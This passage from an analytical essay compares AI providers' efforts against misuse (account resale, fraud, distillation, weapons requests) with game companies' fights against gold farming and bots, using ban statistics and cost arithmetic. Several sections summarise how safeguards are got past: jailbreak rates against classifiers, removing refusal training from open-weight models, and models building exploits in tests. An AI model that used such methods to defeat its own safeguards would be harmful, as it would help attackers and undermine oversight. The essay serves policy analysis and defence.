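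Such a person has a genuine document and a matching face, so even a perfect check would approve them. The check shows that the person exists, but not that the same person will use the account. A provider could refuse to accept the same face again after a ban, which would force resellers to keep finding new people, but the provider would then have to store facial data from honest users as well.

Identity checks can still make resale less profitable. If passing one costs $30, a reseller would lose money paying that for a free account that brings in 70 cents. The shared subscription in the earlier example would make $50 in a full month instead of $80, so it could still be profitable, but an early ban would be more likely to cause a loss. The effect depends largely on how many accounts Anthropic checks. Qian wrote that she could still use Claude from mainland China without being asked for identification.

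People who sell their identities bear risks that the reseller and the customer avoid. Anyone with copies of their documents and images of their face can reuse them to open bank accounts or commit fraud, and the police may then look for the person who sold the identity. A provider that adds an identity check should count these risks among the check's harms, along with the inconvenience to honest users.

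### What the ban totals can show

Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025. The number roughly doubled in the company's next report and then rose almost eightfold in the one for the first half of 2026.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Appeals per 100 bans | Bans reversed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 5.1 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
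| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 3.6 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 3.5 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

A change in what Anthropic counted might explain part of the first increase. The earliest report mentions only violations of the company's usage policy, while the later two also mention its customer terms and its rules on supported countries. Anthropic doesn't say whether its earliest count left out bans under those terms and rules. The last two reports use the same wording, so nothing in it explains the much larger second increase.

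The distillation that Anthropic alleged doesn't explain the 11.4 million accounts either. Even the 25,000 accounts linked to Alibaba would be only about 0.2% of them.

Better detection, more abuse and cheaper accounts can all raise the number of bans by the same amount. If a reseller needs 1,000 working accounts at any time and each lasts 30 days, Anthropic will ban about 6,000 in six months. If better detection cuts that lifespan to three days, Anthropic will ban about 60,000, even though the reseller serves no more customers. The total would also reach 60,000 if accounts still lasted 30 days but the reseller had ten times as many customers, or if accounts became so cheap that it spread the same work over 10,000 of them.

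Of the three explanations in this example, only better detection would be good news. To tell them apart, outsiders would need to know how long the banned accounts had lasted and how much each had used the model. A rising resale price for genuine Claude access would also suggest that detection had improved.

The appeals are a reason to doubt that all the new bans hit throwaway accounts. A reseller who can replace an account cheaply has little reason to appeal, so banning many more of these accounts should have reduced the number of appeals per ban. That rate hardly changed between the last two periods, while the share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled. Resellers may have appealed in bulk, and Anthropic may have become more willing to reverse bans. But the simplest explanation is that Anthropic also banned many more innocent people, at least some of whom were among the 42,000 who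 got their accounts back.

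## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The resale of AI access is the easiest case for a comparison with games, because resellers want money and can't work without accounts. Other kinds of AI misuse fit less well. To apply what game companies have learned to all of them, someone would have to accept an argument with roughly these premises:

1. The attacker needs a service that the operator controls.
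2. Attackers respond to cost.
3. The harm is the sum of many small acts, so less abuse means success.
4. The operator can see the harm.
5. Attackers need labour, which limits how much they can do.
6. The operator gains from enforcing its rules.

If all six conditions hold, bans, detection and higher account costs should work about as well for AI companies as they do for game companies. The conditions are roughly true of gold farming in a subscription game, but each fails for some kind of AI misuse.

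### Leaving the operator's service

Private servers are the gaming counterpart to open-weight models. They are unauthorised copies of a game that outsiders run on their own machines, where the game's operator can't ban anyone. Turtle WoW, a private version of World of Warcraft, had around 500,000 active players by its developers' count, according to GosuGamers. Blizzard sued and won a court order, which also forbade the developers to pass their code to a successor, according to PC Gamer's *Blizzard wins injunction against vanilla World of Warcraft private server*. The server closed in May 2026 after nearly eight years, Notebookcheck reported.

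Blizzard alleged in its complaint against another server, Project Ascension, that the server had drawn more than a million players and used machines in Russia, according to MMOHuts' *Blizzard Sues World of Warcraft Private Server Project Ascension*. Project Ascension also closed after a settlement, according to PlayGround.ru's *Закрытие фанатского сервера Project Ascension вызвало волну критики и бойкот Blizzard*. The makers of a newer server, Emberveil, have switched to cryptocurrency and anonymous services to avoid Turtle WoW's fate, according to PlayGround.ru's *Создатели клиента Unreal Azeroth перешли на криптовалюту и анонимные сервисы*.

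But private servers did little to weaken bans on gold farmers. Coins from Turtle WoW were worthless on Blizzard's servers, so a banned farmer who moved there lost every customer on the official game. A scammer who moves to an open-weight model keeps the same victims, because a phishing email works equally well whichever model wrote it. A private server also has to be easy for players to find, so lawyers can easily find it too. Someone who runs a model at home doesn't need to advertise, and no court can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

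A user banned from a hosted model therefore loses only the difference in capability between that model and the best open-weight one. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this difference in days by looking up when a publicly available hosted model first matched the open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

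The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the best hosted models. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which tested the earlier GLM-5.2, gives a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The two studies used different tests, so they don't show whether the lag has since changed.

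Such figures may make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of about four to six months on benchmarks with public questions but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, which would explain at least part of the difference.

A lag of a few months can be very useful to defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that selected defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software after Anthropic gave them early access to Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. But the lag doesn't stop a romance scammer, who can manage with an older model.

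Few safeguards still work once someone has downloaded a model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that users can trivially disable external filters. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes the model itself, but further training can undo this. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many users lack the skill or incentive to do so. That is only a little reassuring, because one skilled team can remove the safeguards and share the result with everyone else. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI, warns of this. It adds that the largest models need a lot of computing power, which for now favours attackers with money.

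As a precaution, Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks and let selected security partners test the model first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano and colleagues still got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, with methods that never worked against the safeguarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, and chose the tests. But CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, noted of GLM-5.2 that people who run such a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well those resist jailbreaks.

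The most durable safeguard may be to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. The Singapore Consensus cites a study in which filtering biohazard-related text from the training data made a model over ten times more resistant to learning biohazard-related skills later than safeguards added after training did. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) found in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that this advantage could disappear when they changed the test conditions.

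### A fraud ring, a state agency and a would-be mass killer

A fraud ring wants money, so it should respond to cost, but only if the cost is large compared with what the ring takes. Suppose a romance scam needs 2,000 messages and brings in $5,000. At 1 cent a message, the AI model costs the ring $20. If better enforcement raises the price to 20 cents a message, the ring pays $400 and still keeps most of its profit. A spammer who earns a tenth of a cent per message would have stopped at 1 cent. Profit-seeking attackers can therefore differ from one another in their response to cost as much as they differ from spies.

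A state agency can afford to replace accounts, but it has a reason to fear exposure. A hosted model's logs can reveal the agency's targets and methods, and providers publish reports about the groups they catch. That risk may discourage an agency more than any price would. But the agency can continue its operation by running an open-weight model on its own computers, with some loss of quality.

A safeguard can stop someone bent on mass murder only if defeating it takes more money, time or skill than they have. One that takes an expert many hours to defeat is more useful against them than one that can be defeated for a few hundred dollars. But its protection ends if an expert publishes the method or shares a model without safeguards.

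### When one success is too many

Suppose rule-breakers make 10,000 attempts and the operator blocks 99% of them, leaving 100. If each attempt is a $20 sale of gold, illicit sales fall from $200,000 to $2,000. Most game companies would be delighted with that result and would have little reason to spend much more to stop the last 100 sales.

If each attempt is a request for help with a weapon capable of mass killing, 100 people get that help. Preventing 99% of the successes is very valuable, but the remainder is intolerable. The next table shows how much better the safeguard would have to be, assuming that attempts succeed independently.

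| Share of attempts blocked | Expected successes in 10,000 attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | almost 100% |
| 99.99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9999% | 0.01 | 1% |

Anthropic's paid testers found about five serious jailbreaks per million attempts against its most recent published classifier system. At that rate, 10,000 attempts would have about a 5% chance of producing at least one. Most real attackers are probably less skilled than those testers, but their attempts aren't independent, because the first person to find a working method can share it with the rest.

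An attacker who gets an answer from a model still has to obtain materials and make a weapon that works, so other people have a chance to intervene. Tse and colleagues mention mandatory checks by companies that make DNA to order. If such checks are good, the model provider's safeguard doesn't have to be perfect, but the provider doesn't control the checks.

Harm in games is sometimes concentrated rather than spread over many small acts. In EVE Online, a few groups made most of the profit from an exploit that produced free materials. But a game operator can confiscate copied goods, so even a large exploit is easier to tolerate than a small chance of mass death from AI misuse.

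### Harm outside the operator's view

When CCP discovered the exploit in EVE, it could find the culprits in its own database. An AI provider that sees an account writing love letters to forty people can't tell whether any of them sent money. Any loss may appear weeks later, in a bank account in another country. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that even providers of hosted models have only a narrow view of how customers use them.

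This makes detectors harder to build as well as bans harder to time. NCSOFT's game masters could watch a character and decide whether it was a bot, but an AI company that never learns how a conversation ended has to guess whether the conversation involved fraud. So it can't measure how many frauds its detector misses, or tell whether a new safeguard reduced fraud or only led scammers to write less suspicious requests.

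The difference is one of degree. CCP had complete records of its own game and still missed the exploit for years, and an AI provider sees much more when its model works as an agent. If a hosted model breaks into a company's network, its commands and the network's replies pass through the provider's computers, so the provider has a chance to recognise the intrusion while it happens.

### What AI agents do to labour costs

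Wages made up about half the costs of the Beijing gold farm that Heeks described. If its ten workers and manager all worked 12-hour shifts every day, they earned about 35 cents an hour. An ordinary bot cost even less, so labour costs were already protecting games less long before modern AI. A large AI model that studied every screen before acting would probably cost more than 35 cents an hour to run, so for now gold farms have more reason to use AI to write bots than to play the game.

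AI models are becoming good players. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat Slay the Spire, a strategy card game, to winning over 90% of their attempts at its basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, the best model won 20%, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players. The game is turn-based, so a model has time to think before each move, and the result is weak evidence of how models would handle fast fights in an MMO. But an agent that can hold a conversation would undermine one of Blizzard's old checks, in which game masters sent messages to suspected bots.

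The cost of skilled work may matter more. In a controlled test, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users (Lee, 2026, *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*). Firefox has more than 200 million users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

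This labour is cheap but unreliable. AISI tested models on a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. A long run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. But GLM-5.2 stalled after about a third of the 32 steps, even though the network had no active defenders. The security firm Irregular found that the newer GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 complex attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Low prices make failures easier to accept, since a $46 run that works one time in ten costs $460 per success on average.

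Fraud needs less skill, and AI already does the work of a large staff in some fraud operations. The dating-app studio that Anthropic described used AI personas to talk to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. If one worker could handle 50 of those people, the studio would have needed at least 500 workers without AI.

AI lowers defenders' costs too. In the earlier example of rare misuse, a detector flagged 10,094 accounts, of which 95 belonged to misusers. Paying people $30 an hour to spend ten minutes checking each account would cost about $50,000. An AI reviewer at 5 cents per account would cost about $500. It would make mistakes, but the provider could then afford to have people check the accounts that still looked suspicious after its review.

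If AI made both attackers and defenders ten times faster, the balance might not change. A bot that takes two days to repair and then runs for 98 days before the operator detects it works 98% of the time, and it would still do so if those times fell to 0.2 and 9.8 days. The balance changes when one side has a step that AI can't shorten. A game operator can fix its own server for everyone at once, but a browser's makers have to test a fix and get it to millions of computers, and GLM-5.3's attacks worked before the fix arrived. AI therefore threatens the users of ordinary software more than it threatens a game that runs on its operator's servers.

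### Who profits from enforcement

Bots often pay subscriptions, so Jagex's mass ban in 2011 cost it $750,000 a month. The ban was good business only if the bots had been costing Jagex more than that by driving away honest subscribers or using its servers. CCP's mass ban in 2009 greatly reduced the load on EVE Online's servers, so some bots may well cost more to serve than they pay.

Players who suffer from bots are the game operator's customers and can leave, but many of the people harmed by AI misuse have never paid the provider. Suppose a scammer pays a provider $200 a month and steals $10,000 a month from strangers. Ignoring the cost of running the model, the provider makes money by keeping the account unless it expects to bear at least 2% of the loss through lawsuits, fines or a damaged reputation. The fraud damages the provider's reputation only if somebody can trace it to the model,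 and the victim usually can't.

Resale and distillation hurt the provider directly. Stolen cards leave it with unpaid bills, shared subscriptions use more computing than it planned for, and distillation helps its competitors. Providers therefore have more financial reason to pursue resellers than to pursue romance scammers.

In both industries, companies can also lose good customers when they enforce their rules. The players who resemble bots are often the ones who play most, and a programmer who uses an AI model all day may resemble a reseller. A company that worries about this month's revenue will hesitate to ban either.

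The developer of an open-weight model can't ban users who run their own copies. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to Anthropic's restricted Mythos and, according to Baptista and Chen, argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools too. It has a point, since vetting can exclude them. The argument also serves Z.ai's interest in getting people to use its model, just as Anthropic's criticism of GLM-5.3 serves its interest in selling access to a competing one.

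### Would spam or payment fraud fit better?

An obvious objection is that games were chosen because they fit the comparison. Email spam and payment fraud also involve many attackers who adapt to defences, and both have affected far more people than gold farming.

| | Online games | Email spam | Card fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can one company shut the attacker out? | Yes, from its own game | No, anyone can run a mail server | Partly, since banks can refuse payments |
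| Who notices the harm? | The operator and other players | The recipient | Usually the cardholder |
| Who bears most of the loss? | The operator and its players | Recipients and mail companies | Often the bank or the shop |

All three comparisons predict that attackers will adapt, that most flags will be wrong when abuse is rare, and that attackers with small profit margins will quit first. These predictions don't depend on choosing games as the comparison, which is a good reason to trust them.

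But the fight against spam offers a different lesson for open-weight models. No company can ban a spammer from email altogether, so mail companies filter messages where they arrive. If open-weight models are good enough for most fraud, mail filters, bank checks and faster software updates will protect people better than more bans from hosted models. In that case, an AI provider that followed the example of game companies would put too much effort into policing its own accounts.

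Payment fraud suggests a different conclusion about incentives. A cardholder who sees a false charge reports it, and the bank can use the report to improve its detector. The bank or shop often has to cover the loss, as Sony did with its EverQuest II marketplace, so it has a reason to act. If the comparison with card fraud holds, AI providers will be slow to reduce fraud until victims can report it to them and somebody makes them pay for part of the damage. The comparison with games gives more reason for optimism, because game companies lose customers when they do nothing.

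Mail companies, banks and game operators all accept some remaining abuse, so their methods are not a good guide to preventing AI misuse involving weapons of mass killing. Controls on dangerous materials are a closer match, because they are meant to prevent even one success.

### Is the comparison worth using?

A sceptic could reasonably leave out the comparison with games. Simple arithmetic shows why searching for rare misuse produces many false accusations, and economics explains why a ban can raise a seller's price. The game examples illustrate these points but also encourage bad habits, such as counting bans as victories or assuming that banned users have nowhere else to go. The comparison is also least reliable for the most serious harms, where a mistake would do the most damage.

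The strongest reason to study games is that they provide evidence AI companies don't yet publish. Jagex restricted trade in RuneScape and later removed the restriction, so outsiders could see bots decline and return. Cheat shops post their prices, and bot makers have described in interviews and court papers how they responded to each defence. AI providers mostly publish totals and selected cases. Arithmetic alone can show that a ban might fail, but not how quickly a seller recovers or how many customers leave.

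The sceptic is right that the comparison fails for open-weight models and weapons, but the evidence from games is still useful for dealing with resale, bulk account creation and repetitive fraud on hosted models. Resellers run much the same kind of business as gold farms, so a provider fighting them can learn from how game companies handled the same problems, as long as it doesn't judge its protections against weapons by the same standard of success.
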